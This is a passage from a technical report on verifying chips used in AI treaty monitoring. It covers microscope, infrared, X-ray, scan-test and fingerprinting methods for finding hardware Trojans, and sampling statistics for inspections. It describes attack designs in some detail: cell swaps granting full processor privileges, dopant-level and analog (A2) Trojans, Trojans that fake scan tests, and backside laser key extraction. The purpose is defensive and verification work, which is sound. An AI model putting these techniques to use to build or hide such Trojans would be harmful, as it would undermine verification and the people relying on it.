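Puschner and colleagues released their images, reduced design files and software. Walendy, e7p and Becker pointed out in *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the project, that taking the pictures requires an advanced laboratory but analysing them needs only ordinary computers. Two governments could therefore each run their own software on the same pictures and compare the lists of mismatches.

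### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues used the released images to examine whether a better microscope would have prevented the misses. For each cell type, they combined images of up to 50 copies into one map of its vias, which removed most of the noise and dust. They then compared the maps of every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions.

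The similarity score is the share of vias that line up with a via in the other cell. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 line up, the score is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

Five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip scored 1, as did one pair each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips. The closest pair on the 65 nm chip scored 0.97. Most of these look-alikes have opposite functions, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. Sharper images of the same layer wouldn't distinguish two cells whose vias are in the same places, so the problem comes partly from how the factory draws its cells.

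To show how an attacker could use this, the researchers designed a Trojan for Ibex, an open-source processor core. Without moving any wires, they made the processor run every program with the highest privileges by swapping two cells in a 28 nm version, or three in a 65 nm version. Nobody manufactured this Trojan, and a simple test would expose it, because it has no trigger and would let any program into protected memory. Adding a trigger would require swapping many more cells.

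If the joint team controls the design, it can tell the design software to avoid every cell that has a look-alike. The factory could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Avoiding nine cell types in the 28 nm version of Ibex increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. The team should do this for any monitoring chip it designs, but it can't do it for an AI chip that is already on the market.

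Dorschel and colleagues also used their via maps to repeat the original search. They found all six replaced cells on each chip, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software mistook bright spots for vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together. Their search was easier than the first because the answers were already public. Also, none of the original replacements was a perfect look-alike.

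### Recovering a circuit without a trusted layout

If the team has no layout, or doesn't trust the one it has, it can try circuit extraction, working out the netlist from the chip alone. This takes much more work than a comparison. Technicians image every layer that carries signals, and software identifies the transistors, wires and vias, stacks the layers, and traces each connection from gate to gate. A speck of dust that would cause one false alarm in a comparison can break a wire in the recovered netlist. Karadağ and colleagues consider full automation unrealistic, so people have to correct the result.

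The netlist has no names or explanations, so an analyst may face hundreds of thousands of gates without knowing which ones form an adder or store a key. In *HAL*, Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) describe an open-source program of the same name that can group storage elements into registers, recognise arithmetic and encryption circuits, and simulate parts of the design.

In one example, someone has hidden a Trojan in an encryption circuit. HAL finds the circuit, reconstructs its registers and draws a diagram of how data flow between them. The registers for the secret key and the unencrypted message should not connect directly to the encrypted output. If the diagram shows such connections, the chip may release the key when it receives a certain message. The analyst then examines the gates along the suspicious path.

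This can reveal a designer's backdoor that a comparison with the designer's own layout would miss. But somebody has to supply HAL with the netlist and a description of each type of gate, because it doesn't work from images. Obtaining a chip's netlist takes months of work and expensive equipment, according to *HAL*, a 2019 conference talk about the program.

If the designer has disclosed the source code, the team can check the layout against it instead. Baker and colleagues also mention rerunning the design software to see whether it produces the same layout. However, the software's output can vary between runs, and running it for a modern design may require 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

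Speith and colleagues know of no other publicly maintained program for this kind of analysis, and no commercial equivalent. Other tools in the field are often hard to reuse. Karadağ and colleagues examined all 30 sets of software or data published with the papers they reviewed and could reproduce the main results for only seven. The open research is also concentrated in Bochum, where Steffen Becker and Christof Paar work. They co-authored the blind test, the study of look-alike cells, the review and the paper on HAL. Each government should have its own laboratory repeat these methods before relying on them.

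### Trojans that change only the doping

The dopant Trojan that Cankaya cites against mutually trusted processors comes from *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), by Georg Becker and colleagues. They changed the type of dopant in a few transistors so that some gates always gave the same output. In a random number generator based on Intel's design, this made the numbers much easier to guess. The metal and vias still matched the layout, so the researchers expected the Trojan to go unnoticed in an inspection under a microscope.

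A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki et al., 2014) showed that such changes can be visible through an effect called passive voltage contrast. Technicians remove the wiring down to the metal contacts that touch the transistors, and the microscope's beam then charges those contacts. Whether the charge drains away depends on the dopants underneath, so contacts above different dopants differ in brightness. The researchers tested this on a chip they had made for the purpose, whose hidden circuits relied on the same principle as the Trojan.

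It was less clear whether this would work on a large commercial chip. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) accepted that microscopes could reveal dopant Trojans in theory, but called it extremely difficult in practice for large modern designs. Later work has made it somewhat more practical. An image in *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* (2017) shows doping differences across about 0.64 mm² of an Opteron, a commercial server processor. An article in the failure-analysis magazine EDFA (2025) describes how engineers can work from the back of a 10 nm chip and see doped regions called n-wells before removing any wiring.

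An n-well is much larger than the altered part of a single transistor, and these engineers were not searching for an unknown Trojan. A factory could also change the amount of a dopant rather than its type, which would probably be harder to see. Dorschel and colleagues expect consistent dopant images of an entire chip to be costly and difficult to obtain. Cankaya's example therefore shows that an ordinary SEM comparison isn't enough, but it doesn't show that dopant Trojans are undetectable. On a small chip, the team could add dopant imaging for the circuits that handle keys and random numbers.

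The same effect can reveal data stored in a chip. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) used it to read a type of permanent memory that often holds keys and factory settings. Inspectors could use this to check settings that a layout doesn't show, such as whether the maker has switched off a test mode. But an attacker who got hold of a chip could also use it to steal the key, so the two governments should give every device a different key.

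### The analog Trojan A2

*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), by Yang and colleagues, describes a Trojan that may need only one extra gate. It contains a tiny capacitor that gains a little charge whenever a nearby wire switches. In normal use, the charge leaks away. If the attacker runs a program that makes the wire switch rapidly for long enough, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and changes one stored bit, which gives the program full control of the processor. Yang and colleagues had a working chip made with this Trojan.

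Digital tests are unlikely to set off A2 by accident, and it doesn't appear in the approved netlist because the factory adds it later. But unlike a dopant Trojan, it needs extra parts and connections where the layout has none. The blue team found all 16 added cells, which suggests that an SEM comparison could also find A2, though that test didn't include it.

An attacker could disguise the capacitor as one of the many that steady a chip's power supply. The wire that charges it would then be the best clue, so the team would have to image the lower wiring layers as well as the cells. Baker and colleagues also think imaging selected parts of a chip may reveal analog Trojans. Software that recovers only digital gates is less suitable, because it might ignore an unfamiliar capacitor or treat it as dirt.

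Designers can make it harder for the factory to add a backdoor. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing wires around important connections so that tampering is evident, and cites an earlier system, R2D2, for detecting A2 while the chip is running. If the designer is the attacker, however, A2 could already be in the layout, and the team would have to find it by checking the layout for anything beyond the approved netlist.

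### Chips with features smaller than 28 nm

Leading AI chips have much smaller features than any chip in the blind test. Karadağ and colleagues reviewed papers on recovering circuits from chips. Forty of the papers disclosed the feature size, and most of those covered chips between 180 and 28 nm. Only four dealt with FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers introduced around 2012, and none dealt with the gate-all-around transistors that followed around 2022. The review left out papers that were only about Trojans, but those depend on the same methods of preparing and imaging chips.

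Companies and intelligence agencies seldom publish such work, so they may have progressed further. EDFA's account of 10 nm chips shows that failure analysts can prepare some of them, but it also says that the profession's roadmap lists removing layers across a full chip as a significant challenge. Even if analysts can see the cells, they may struggle to tell them apart. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as features shrink, because designers have to pack them into more regular patterns. Their only evidence for this prediction is one 28 nm chip.

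### How long one AI chip would take

The blue team imaged 0.962 mm² of the 28 nm chip in about 36 hours. Suppose the main die of a large AI accelerator has an area of 800 mm², which is close to the largest that standard factory equipment can print in one piece. At the same speed, a single layer would take:

800 ÷ 0.962 × 36 ≈ 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years

The other three chips give estimates between 1.1 and 4.6 years, so the result depends heavily on the microscope's settings. The result also covers only one layer. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips, which would bring the total to about 340 years for one microscope.

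That total is probably too high for the upper layers, whose wires are wider and need less detail. The estimate of 3.4 years may be far too low for the transistor layer. If its smaller features required pixels half as wide, the microscope would have to record four times as many, and the layer would take nearly 14 years. A microscope would need to be hundreds of times faster to inspect a whole chip within a few months.

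The number of false alarms would also grow. The blue team had 360 on the 28 nm chip, and an 800 mm² chip would produce about 300,000 even if its cells were no more densely packed. Checking them at one minute each would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

### Imaging only the security module

Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by imaging only certain parts of a chip, such as a known security module. At the blue team's speed, imaging one layer of a 1 mm² module would take about 37 hours, and twenty layers would take roughly a month, plus the time to prepare the samples. The blind test covered areas of about this size, so the proposal is much closer to what researchers have done.

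But a module that passes inspection can still be a decoy, so inspectors also have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip, some of which may cross the whole die. On an AI chip, they could end up having to inspect much of the surrounding design after all. With a separate security chip, they know from the start which area to image.

### Working in parallel

Baker and colleagues also describe how inspectors could work faster by doing several things at once:

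- **Across layers.** The team takes a separate copy of the chip for each layer and removes material only down to that layer. With 100 copies and 100 microscopes, it could image all the layers of the 800 mm² die in the 3.4 years that one layer takes.
- **Within a layer.** The team divides each layer among many electron beams. With 100 beams per layer, the time would fall to about 300 hours, or less than two weeks.
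- **Across repeated samples.** Several pictures of the same layer help to remove noise, and the team can take them from different copies at the same time.

None of this reduces the total amount of imaging. Combining the first two methods would require 10,000 beams and technicians who could prepare 100 chips without serious mistakes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the expense and note that a machine for making photomasks already uses about 260,000 beams, which suggests that very large numbers of beams are possible. But those machines draw patterns, and an inspection machine would also have to detect the electrons returning from each beam and keep the signals apart.

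Using a different copy of the chip for each layer also weakens the inspection if the factory altered only some of the chips. If half the chips contain a Trojan that changes a single layer, the team has an even chance of imaging that layer on a clean copy and missing the Trojan. The team should therefore image several copies of the layers most likely to contain a Trojan, even if the first images show none.

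### Stacked memory and packages with several dies

The package of an AI accelerator usually contains more than the main die. High-bandwidth memory consists of several memory dies stacked on a base die, which contains control circuits. Another piece of silicon often connects the stacks to the processor. If an accelerator had six stacks, each with eight memory dies and a base die, inspectors would have 54 more dies to examine. At 100 mm² each, these dies would have a total area of 5,400 mm², nearly seven times the area of an 800 mm² main die.

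Technicians can mill off the lid over the dies, but must then separate the stacks without damaging the layers they want to see. They also need a trusted layout for each die, and the memory usually comes from a different company than the processor. Most of a memory die is easy to compare because it repeats a small pattern. The base die and the control circuits deserve more attention, since a Trojan there could copy or alter data on its way to the processor.

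The team can avoid some of this work if it trusts the main die to encrypt data before storing them, as with a closed memory controller, and to check them for changes when reading them back. For a monitoring chip, it would be simpler to put the processor and a small amount of memory on one die with features no smaller than 28 nm. Inspectors would then have only one layout to check, and researchers have already tested the method on this kind of chip.

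## Inspecting chips without destroying them

Inspecting a chip with an electron microscope destroys it, so the joint team needs other methods for the chips it installs. The team can look through the silicon with infrared light, run electrical tests, or measure the chip's power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions. X-rays can show much finer detail, but they are slow and so far usually require taking the chip apart first.

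### Looking through the back of a chip

*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) introduced a cheap way to photograph the circuits of a chip already soldered to its board. Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware engineer, also helped design Baochip-1x, the mostly open processor.

Silicon absorbs visible light because each photon has enough energy to free an electron in the crystal. Infrared photons have less energy, and between wavelengths of about 1,000 and 1,100 nm they no longer have enough, so silicon becomes transparent. Camera sensors are also made of silicon, so they stop detecting light over much the same range. IRIS uses the narrow band where silicon lets some light through and sensors still detect some. At 1,000 nm, a sensor may keep a tenth of its peak sensitivity, and silicon 0.3 mm thick lets through about a tenth of the light. The picture is therefore about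 100 times dimmer than one taken in visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

Many modern packages hold the chip face down, with its circuits towards the board and bare silicon on top. Infrared light enters through this back surface, passes the transistors, reflects from the lowest layer of metal and returns to a camera. An ordinary digital camera with its infrared filter removed can take the picture. Earlier researchers took similar pictures with a laser microscope that costs roughly a million dollars.

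Huang has since built an automated version, which he describes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on his blog, bunnie studios. This version images a square millimetre in seconds, while the electron microscope in the Bochum blind test took about a day and a half to image the same area of a single layer. The team could therefore photograph every monitoring chip it installs.

The wavelength of the light limits the detail. The smallest distance *d* that a microscope can separate is roughly

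*d* = λ ÷ (2 × NA)

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. With λ = 1,050 nm and an NA of 0.5, *d* is about 1 micrometre (µm). In air, NA can't exceed 1, so no ordinary lens can do better than about half a micrometre. A typical logic gate on a 28 nm chip is only about 0.8 µm tall. A lens of solid silicon pressed against the chip could improve on this. One of Huang's readers passed on an estimate of 50 to 65 nm for such a lens, but the formula gives about 150 nm at best.

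The table shows what Huang thinks IRIS can establish, and what electrical tests would have to add.

| Chip's feature size | What the infrared image can show | What the electrical test has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | Individual gates, so inspectors have a reasonable chance of counting them all | A simple test may be enough |
| 22 nm | Gates only a few pixels wide, which limits hidden logic to a couple of dozen extra flip-flops (circuits that store one bit) | Make evasion require dozens of extra gates |
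| Most advanced | Only large blocks, such as memories and processor cores | Make evasion require hundreds of extra gates |

These are Huang's own estimates from pictures of known chips. Unlike in the Bochum test, no red team had hidden logic in the chips for him to find. The 22 nm estimate might improve, because that chip's unpolished back blurred the picture.

An attacker could still do a lot with the space of a couple of dozen flip-flops. If each takes up as much space as five simple gates, 24 of them would cover the area of 120 gates, which by the Flashbots estimate is about enough for a trigger that recognises a 64-bit number. The image also shows little of the wiring above the lowest metal layer, so a factory could reconnect existing gates without visibly changing the image. It doesn't show dopant changes either.

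IRIS is even less suitable for AI accelerators. Inspectors would have to remove the heat sink and any metal lid, and could then check only large blocks. Some new chips also receive their power through metal on the back, which blocks the view completely. Huang therefore proposes keeping important keys in a separate security chip that people can inspect. He thinks one with 22 or 28 nm features would be fast enough.

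### Why a chip can pass its own test

Almost every chip goes through a test of its scan chains before sale. A scan chain is wiring that links the chip's registers so that a tester can load and read them:

1. The tester switches the chip to test mode, which joins the registers into one or more long chains.
2. The tester feeds in ones and zeros until every register holds a chosen value.
3. The chip runs for one ordinary clock cycle. The gates between the registers calculate new values, and the registers store them.
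4. The tester shifts these values out and compares them with the values the netlist predicts.

With enough patterns, the tester can work out what logic lies between the registers. This covers details too small for IRIS to image, including the wiring between gates. Nobody can try every pattern on a large circuit, but a modest number is enough to find most manufacturing faults.

A Trojan can evade this test because the chip receives a signal when test mode is on. Suppose a factory has altered the circuit that compares two evaluation computers' verdicts, so that it sometimes approves a false one. The factory could also include an unaltered copy for the chip to use only in test mode. The chip would then give the right answer to every test pattern. Huang describes the problem as circular, because the test relies on a circuit to report on itself.

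The chip's owner often can't run the electrical test, because manufacturers keep the test patterns secret and may permanently disable the scan chains after the factory test. They do this because anyone who can use the chains can read the chip's entire internal state, including its keys. A joint team that designed its own chip could run the test before the chip generated its signing key, then blow a fuse to disable the chains. After that, inspectors could repeat the infrared imaging but not the electrical test.

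### Combining the image with the test

If a Trojan fakes the test by using an unmodified copy of a 500-gate comparison circuit, the factory has to add about 500 gates plus a switch. An infrared image of a 22 nm chip should reveal such a large addition, so imaging limits how much logic a Trojan can use to fake the test.

However, a Trojan that disconnects itself in test mode might need only a few gates, so the designers have to make the test harder to fake. Huang suggests a test that mixes values from normal operation and test mode into a checksum. To produce the right checksum while misbehaving, a Trojan would have to keep its own record of the mixed values. The more bits the test uses, the more flip-flops the Trojan needs, until it becomes large enough to see.

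In 2023, he calculated that a few bits would be enough on a 28 nm chip, because the added logic would cover several square micrometres and change how that area scattered the light. His later limit of a couple of dozen flip-flops at 22 nm suggests this was optimistic. For 22 nm chips, he now proposes splitting the scan chain into several segments and testing them with patterns that can't be predicted from one another.

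An attacker might also scatter the extra gates across the chip to make them harder to notice. Running the test at full speed helps prevent this, because signals would take too long to reach distant gates. A factory could also build a Trojan from the spare gates that many commercial chips contain for late repairs. Designers can connect these gates to the scan chain so that any use of them changes the test results. One reader also suggested covering unused areas with metal on the lowest layer, which would leave no room to connect a Trojan's gates.

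This combination is promising for a small monitoring chip, but it isn't finished. Huang calls its results probabilistic, because both the image and the test patterns can miss something. When he described the automated machine, he was still training software to recognise and count gates. He also hoped to prove mathematically how much logic a given test could miss. Neither method can find a backdoor that is already in the approved netlist.

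### Counting the memory in Baochip-1x

A device can overwrite all its memory when it starts to erase any malicious code left from earlier, but this works only if it has no undeclared memory. A designer could add a few kilobytes that respond only after the processor sends a secret sequence of words, and software would have practically no chance of finding them. In *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), another post on his blog, Huang says that this much extra memory would not change the size of Baochip-1x, and that its effect on power use would be too small to distinguish from normal manufacturing differences.

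A separate hidden memory block would show up in an infrared image. Every memory block needs circuits that select its rows and read its columns, so even the smallest block is far larger than the details IRIS can resolve. The number of blocks visible in Baochip-1x matches the number in its published source code, which rules out a separate hidden block.

An attacker could instead enlarge an existing block. Huang examines one from the processor's data cache, which according to the source code stores 1,024 words of 32 bits each. The image shows a central strip with 16 column circuits on each side, or 32 in total, one for each bit of a word. It also shows eight dark rectangles that contain the storage cells. The cells themselves are too small to see, so he calculates the number of rows:

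1,024 × 32 = 32,768 bits in the block

32,768 ÷ 8 = 4,096 bits in each rectangle

4,096 ÷ (16 column circuits × 4 bits per circuit in each row) = 64 rows

The image confirms the width of the memory, but the row count comes from the source code. An extra row might escape notice, though an extra column would need its own visible circuit. A row across the whole block holds four words, or 128 bits, enough for a common type of encryption key.

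An attacker who adds a row of memory by editing the design would have to use the factory's standard memory blocks. Going from 1,024 words to 1,028 would then require another level of address circuits, which would be visible. An attacker inside the factory could draw a special row by hand. Huang thinks an infrared scan would probably reveal such a row at 22 nm, but he can't rule out one small enough to escape detection. The team could examine a suspicious block on another copy of the chip with an electron microscope.

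He concludes that inspection reduces the possible hidden memory from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes. The verifier could then fill all the declared memory with random data and ask the device for a hash of it. This would leave almost no room for malicious code during the check, and the attacker would also need to hide the logic that controls the extra bytes.

The post demonstrates the method on a chip whose designers wanted it inspected and in which nobody had planted hidden memory. The detailed images came from an expensive laser microscope. Huang says a home-built IRIS can resolve many of the same details, though less clearly. The two governments could learn more by ordering a few copies of a monitoring chip with extra rows of memory and testing whether the other side's inspectors could find them.

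### How attackers can use the same view

An exposed back also makes a chip easier to attack. *Is Backside the New Backdoor in Modern SoCs?* (Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues) describes how an attacker can point an infrared laser at a single transistor and read its state from small changes in the reflected light. Lasers with wavelengths below about 1,100 nm can also flip stored bits. Industrial and academic laboratories offer suitable microscopes for a few hundred dollars an hour.

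This is a serious problem when the device is in the prover's building, because the prover could extract the signing key and forge reports. The team could inspect the chip and then cover it with an opaque, tamper-evident enclosure, but later inspections would require opening the enclosure.

Inspectors could also borrow attackers' methods. One method is to scan a running chip and highlight every circuit that switches at a chosen frequency. Vashistha and colleagues explain that an attacker can find the flip-flops by setting the scan to the clock frequency. An inspector might use the same scan to count them, though it would not reveal a dormant Trojan with no clock connection.

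### X-ray ptychography

An airport-style X-ray shows a chip's outline and the wires in its package, but almost nothing of its circuits. Ptychography shows much more by using a computer in place of a lens, because no X-ray lens can focus on details only a few nanometres wide. A beam of coherent X-rays, whose waves are in step, passes through a small spot on the chip and forms an interference pattern on a detector. The chip then moves by less than the width of the beam, so the next spot overlaps the first. A program searches for the structure that best fits all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles produces a three-dimensional image that includes the chip's internal wiring.

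Researchers at the Swiss Light Source have imaged part of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nm, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. This is fine enough to see individual transistors. But they first used an ion beam to cut the sample, less than 5 µm across, out of the chip. Data collection took 40 hours, and upgrading the facility could in theory reduce that to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024).

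A related method, ptychographic laminography, can image a chosen area of a whole die without cutting out a piece. In *The Naked Chip*, Levi and Aeppli (2022) explain that their X-rays can penetrate only about 30 µm, while a chip seen from the side may be 10 mm wide. They therefore tilt the chip to shorten the beam's path through it, then rotate it in its own plane. To test the method on a 16 nm chip, they put a small error in the design file, and the mismatch with the image was immediately obvious.

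The method is described as non-destructive, but this applies to the die, not the packaged device. Technicians would have to remove the chip from its package and thin the silicon, which may be ten times as thick as the 30 µm limit. The circuits could survive, but the chip would need a new package before anyone could use it again.

The method is also slow. A scan at 19 nm resolution took 60 hours for an area 40 µm wide. If that area was square, the rate was

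40 × 40 ÷ 60 ≈ 27 µm² per hour

Scanning a 1 mm² security module would then take more than four years, whereas imaging twenty layers with an electron microscope was estimated to take about a month. A coarser scan, at 500 nm, covered a square 0.3 mm wide in 30 hours.

Levi and Aeppli expected brighter sources and better optics to eventually raise the useful X-ray flux by a factor of 10,000. If the speed rose as much, imaging the module would take about four hours. Progress since then has been uneven. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), including Levi and Aeppli, still say in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are now trying to take fewer measurements by using the regular, layered structure of chips.

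The necessary facilities are enormous. Photonics Online's *Argonne Celebrates Successful Completion Of The Advanced Photon Source Upgrade* (2026) reports that the United States spent $815 million and more than a decade upgrading one synchrotron, which is now the brightest in the world. ASNT's *Radiographic Testing* reports that experiments there ran 100 times faster with AI reconstructing the images than similar experiments without it. A single graphics processor handled 1.3 terabytes in real time, which would otherwise have taken about 2,500 processor hours.

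AI reconstruction would remove a computing bottleneck, but it may be risky in a search for Trojans, because a model that has learned what chips usually look like might replace an unusual detail with a normal one. The joint team should test the software on chips with planted changes. It should also give both governments the original interference patterns, so that each can reconstruct the image independently.

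Smaller machines may make X-ray inspection more accessible. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine et al., 2026) describes an electron microscope adapted for this purpose at the standards agency NIST. Its electron beam hits a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip, producing X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide. The rays pass through the circuits and spread out on their way to a detector about 256 mm away. This spreading magnifies the image roughly 25,000 times.

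The NIST machine imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over ten hours, at a resolution of 75 to 80 nm. Imaging the same region had taken about 240 hours with the previous detector, and Fonseca and colleagues calculate that less than two hours would have produced comparable images. Each government could afford its own machine. But the researchers first removed all but six of the chip's circuit layers and thinned the silicon to 8.6 µm, so this method isn't yet suitable for chips that have to go back into service.

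### Fingerprinting by power, timing and emissions

Extra gates draw power, can slow down signals and give off weak electromagnetic fields. Inspectors can measure these effects from outside, but they need to know what a clean chip looks like. In 2007, researchers at IBM and Worcester Polytechnic Institute proposed a way to find out:

1. Inspectors record the power use or emissions of several chips while each performs the same calculations.
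2. They take those chips apart under a microscope to confirm that they contain no Trojan.
3. They use the recorded measurements to define a normal range.
4. They measure every other chip in the same way and investigate any that fall outside the range.

In simulations, this method revealed Trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the circuit around them. Real chips are harder to compare because their transistors differ slightly in size and doping, so measurements vary from chip to chip.

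Suppose clean chips of one design use between 95 and 105 milliwatts. A Trojan with 100 gates in a million-gate chip might add about 0.01 milliwatts. Inspectors can average out electrical noise by repeating a measurement thousands of times, but this doesn't remove the variation between chips. They have a better chance with a small probe held over one part of the chip. If the probe picks up only 1,000 gates, the Trojan's 100 gates increase that number by 10%. Inspectors can also time individual signals, since a Trojan that monitors a wire slightly slows the signals on it, even while dormant.

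Liu, Jin and Makris tested fingerprinting in 2013 on 40 real wireless chips with 350 nm features. Their Trojans leaked an encryption key by changing the radio signal slightly, within the range of normal manufacturing variation. The usual production tests missed them, but a statistical analysis of the transmission power could distinguish infected chips from clean ones. These Trojans were easier to find than dormant ones because they affected the signal every time the chip sent encrypted data.

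Fingerprinting can't expose a Trojan that is in every chip unless the team finds it in the reference chips with the microscope. It is most useful for checking that the chips in the monitoring devices are the same as those the team took apart. To do this, both governments would need to measure the reference chips together and keep copies of the results. They should also keep the temperature, voltage and test program the same for every measurement, since a change in any of these could shift the results more than a small Trojan would.

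### The methods compared

The figures for IRIS are Huang's estimates, while those for electron microscopy and X-rays come from experiments.

| Method | Smallest detectable change | Time | Equipment | Does the chip survive? | Are tools and data open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope comparison | One replaced cell at 28 nm, though the blind test missed three of six | About 37 hours per mm² for one layer | Electron microscope and a laboratory for removing layers | No | Yes: the Bochum images, reduced design files and software |
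| IRIS | One gate at 130 nm; a couple of dozen flip-flops at 22 nm | Seconds per mm² | Modified camera, microscope and infrared lamps | Yes, on its board | Yes: machine designs and software |
| Scan chains | One wrong gate or connection, unless a Trojan fakes the test | Short enough for routine factory use | Chip tester and the right patterns | Yes | Rarely: makers keep the patterns secret |
| IRIS with scan chains | Any Trojan that needs more logic to fake the test than the image could miss | Minutes for the image, plus the test | Both of the above | Yes | Only if the maker releases the patterns |
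| X-ray laminography | Details of about 19 nm | 60 hours for an area 40 µm wide | Synchrotron | The die can, but not its package | Methods published; few facilities |
| X-ray ptychography of a cut-out piece | Details of about 4 nm | 40 hours for a piece under 5 µm wide | Synchrotron and ion beam | No | Methods published; few facilities |
| Laboratory X-ray tomography | Details of 75 to 80 nm | About 10 hours for 1,200 µm³ | Adapted electron microscope and X-ray detector | No, because of the thinning | Method published; custom-built machine |
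| Fingerprinting | Depends on how much clean chips differ | Short once the reference measurements exist | Power meter, timing equipment or field probe | Yes, except the reference chips | Only if both sides share the reference measurements |

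## How many chips to inspect, and how to keep them unchanged afterwards

Examining a chip with the electron microscope destroys it, so the joint team has to judge the installed chips by a sample. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors compare a small number of randomly selected chips with the intended design. The minimum sample size depends on how many altered chips it would take to break the treaty.

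### The chance of finding an altered chip

Suppose a share *f* of the chips in a fleet contain a hardware Trojan, and inspectors notice it in a share *p* of the altered chips they examine. If they pick one chip at random, the chance that it is altered and that they notice is *f* × *p*, so the chance that they find nothing is 1 − *fp*. If they examine *n* chips, the chance that they find nothing in any of them is (1 − *fp*)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

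1 − (1 − *fp*)<sup>n</sup>

Inspectors who check plant shipments for pests use the same formula, which appears in an appendix to the International Plant Protection Convention's standard *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008).

The formula is slightly pessimistic because inspectors don't put a chip back after examining it. Each clean chip they remove makes the next one a little more likely to be altered. For a fleet of *N* chips, *D* of them altered, the exact chance with perfect detection is

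1 − (*N* − *D*)/*N* × (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next chip is clean if all the earlier ones were. To allow for imperfect detection, IPPC multiplies *D* by *p* and rounds down.

The table shows how many chips the team would need to inspect from a fleet of 100,000 AI accelerators to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The costs assume $30,000 per chip, as in the earlier estimate for replacing insecure H100s. The last column comes from the simpler formula, except in the bottom row.

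| Altered chips in the fleet | Sample with perfect detection | Cost of the destroyed chips | Sample if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 | $0.9 million | 36 |
| 1,000 (1%) | 298 | $8.9 million | 373 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,950 | $88.5 million | 3,744 |
| 1 | 95,000 | $2.85 billion | Impossible: the chance can't exceed 80% |

If the team examined 298 chips assuming perfect detection, but *p* was really 0.8, its chance of finding at least one of the 1,000 altered chips would be 91% instead of 95%.

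For large fleets, the sample size depends very little on fleet size. With 1% of chips altered, IPPC gives a sample of 258 chips for a fleet of 1,000 and 298 for a fleet of 200,000. A treaty therefore shouldn't require inspectors to sample a fixed percentage of chips. A 1% rule would mean destroying 1,000 chips from a fleet of 100,000, far more than necessary. In a fleet of 1,000, inspectors would take only 10 chips and have about a 10% chance of finding an altered one.

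The team should instead start from the smallest violation that matters. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections this way. It calculates its chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough defects for someone to acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material. If a secret training run needed 10,000 doctored accelerators, 29 samples would be enough to look for it. Even if inspectors noticed only half of the doctored accelerators they examined, 59 samples would be enough.

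### Money and microscope time

Destroying 298 accelerators would cost 0.3% of the fleet's $3 billion value, which meets Cankaya's goal of keeping verification below 1% of the hardware's cost. Destroying 2,950 would cost about 3%.

Microscope time is a much tighter limit. At the speed of the Bochum blind test, one microscope would take about 3.4 years to image one layer of an accelerator's main die, and about 1,000 years to image that layer on 298 chips. Imaging twenty layers of a 1 mm² security module on each chip would take one microscope about 25 years, or 25 microscopes one year, which is expensive but possible for a government.

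Baker and colleagues describe a faster method that uses a separate copy of the chip for each layer. It would destroy more chips, because the team would need a full sample for every layer. For twenty layers, the team would destroy 5,960 chips, worth about $179 million.

### When a larger sample doesn't help

The formula assumes that each inspection succeeds or fails independently, as it would if dust hid the change on one chip in five. But a factory would probably put the same Trojan in every chip it altered. If the Trojan swaps two cells that look identical under the microscope, the team will miss it in every chip. If the team thinks there is a 20% chance that the factory has used a Trojan its method can't reveal, its chance of success can't exceed 80%, however many chips it examines. It would do better to examine some chips with another method, such as dopant imaging.

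Inspectors may also find it easier to take every chip from a few racks than to take single chips from hundreds of racks. IPPC considers this method, called cluster sampling, often the most practical, but it works badly when the altered chips are close together. Suppose the 100,000 accelerators fill 1,000 racks, and the prover has put all 1,000 altered ones in ten racks. If inspectors pick three racks at random, they get 300 chips but have only a 3% chance of finding an altered one. If they draw 300 individual chips at random from the whole fleet, the chance is 95%, wherever the altered ones are.

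Sampling offers little protection when a single altered chip could do serious harm. If one chip in 100,000 is altered, a sample of 298 has a 0.3% chance of including it. Aarne and Petrie noted that one compromised device might be enough to steal a model. The team would have to inspect every device that could do such harm without destroying it, or design the system so that no single device could do serious harm.

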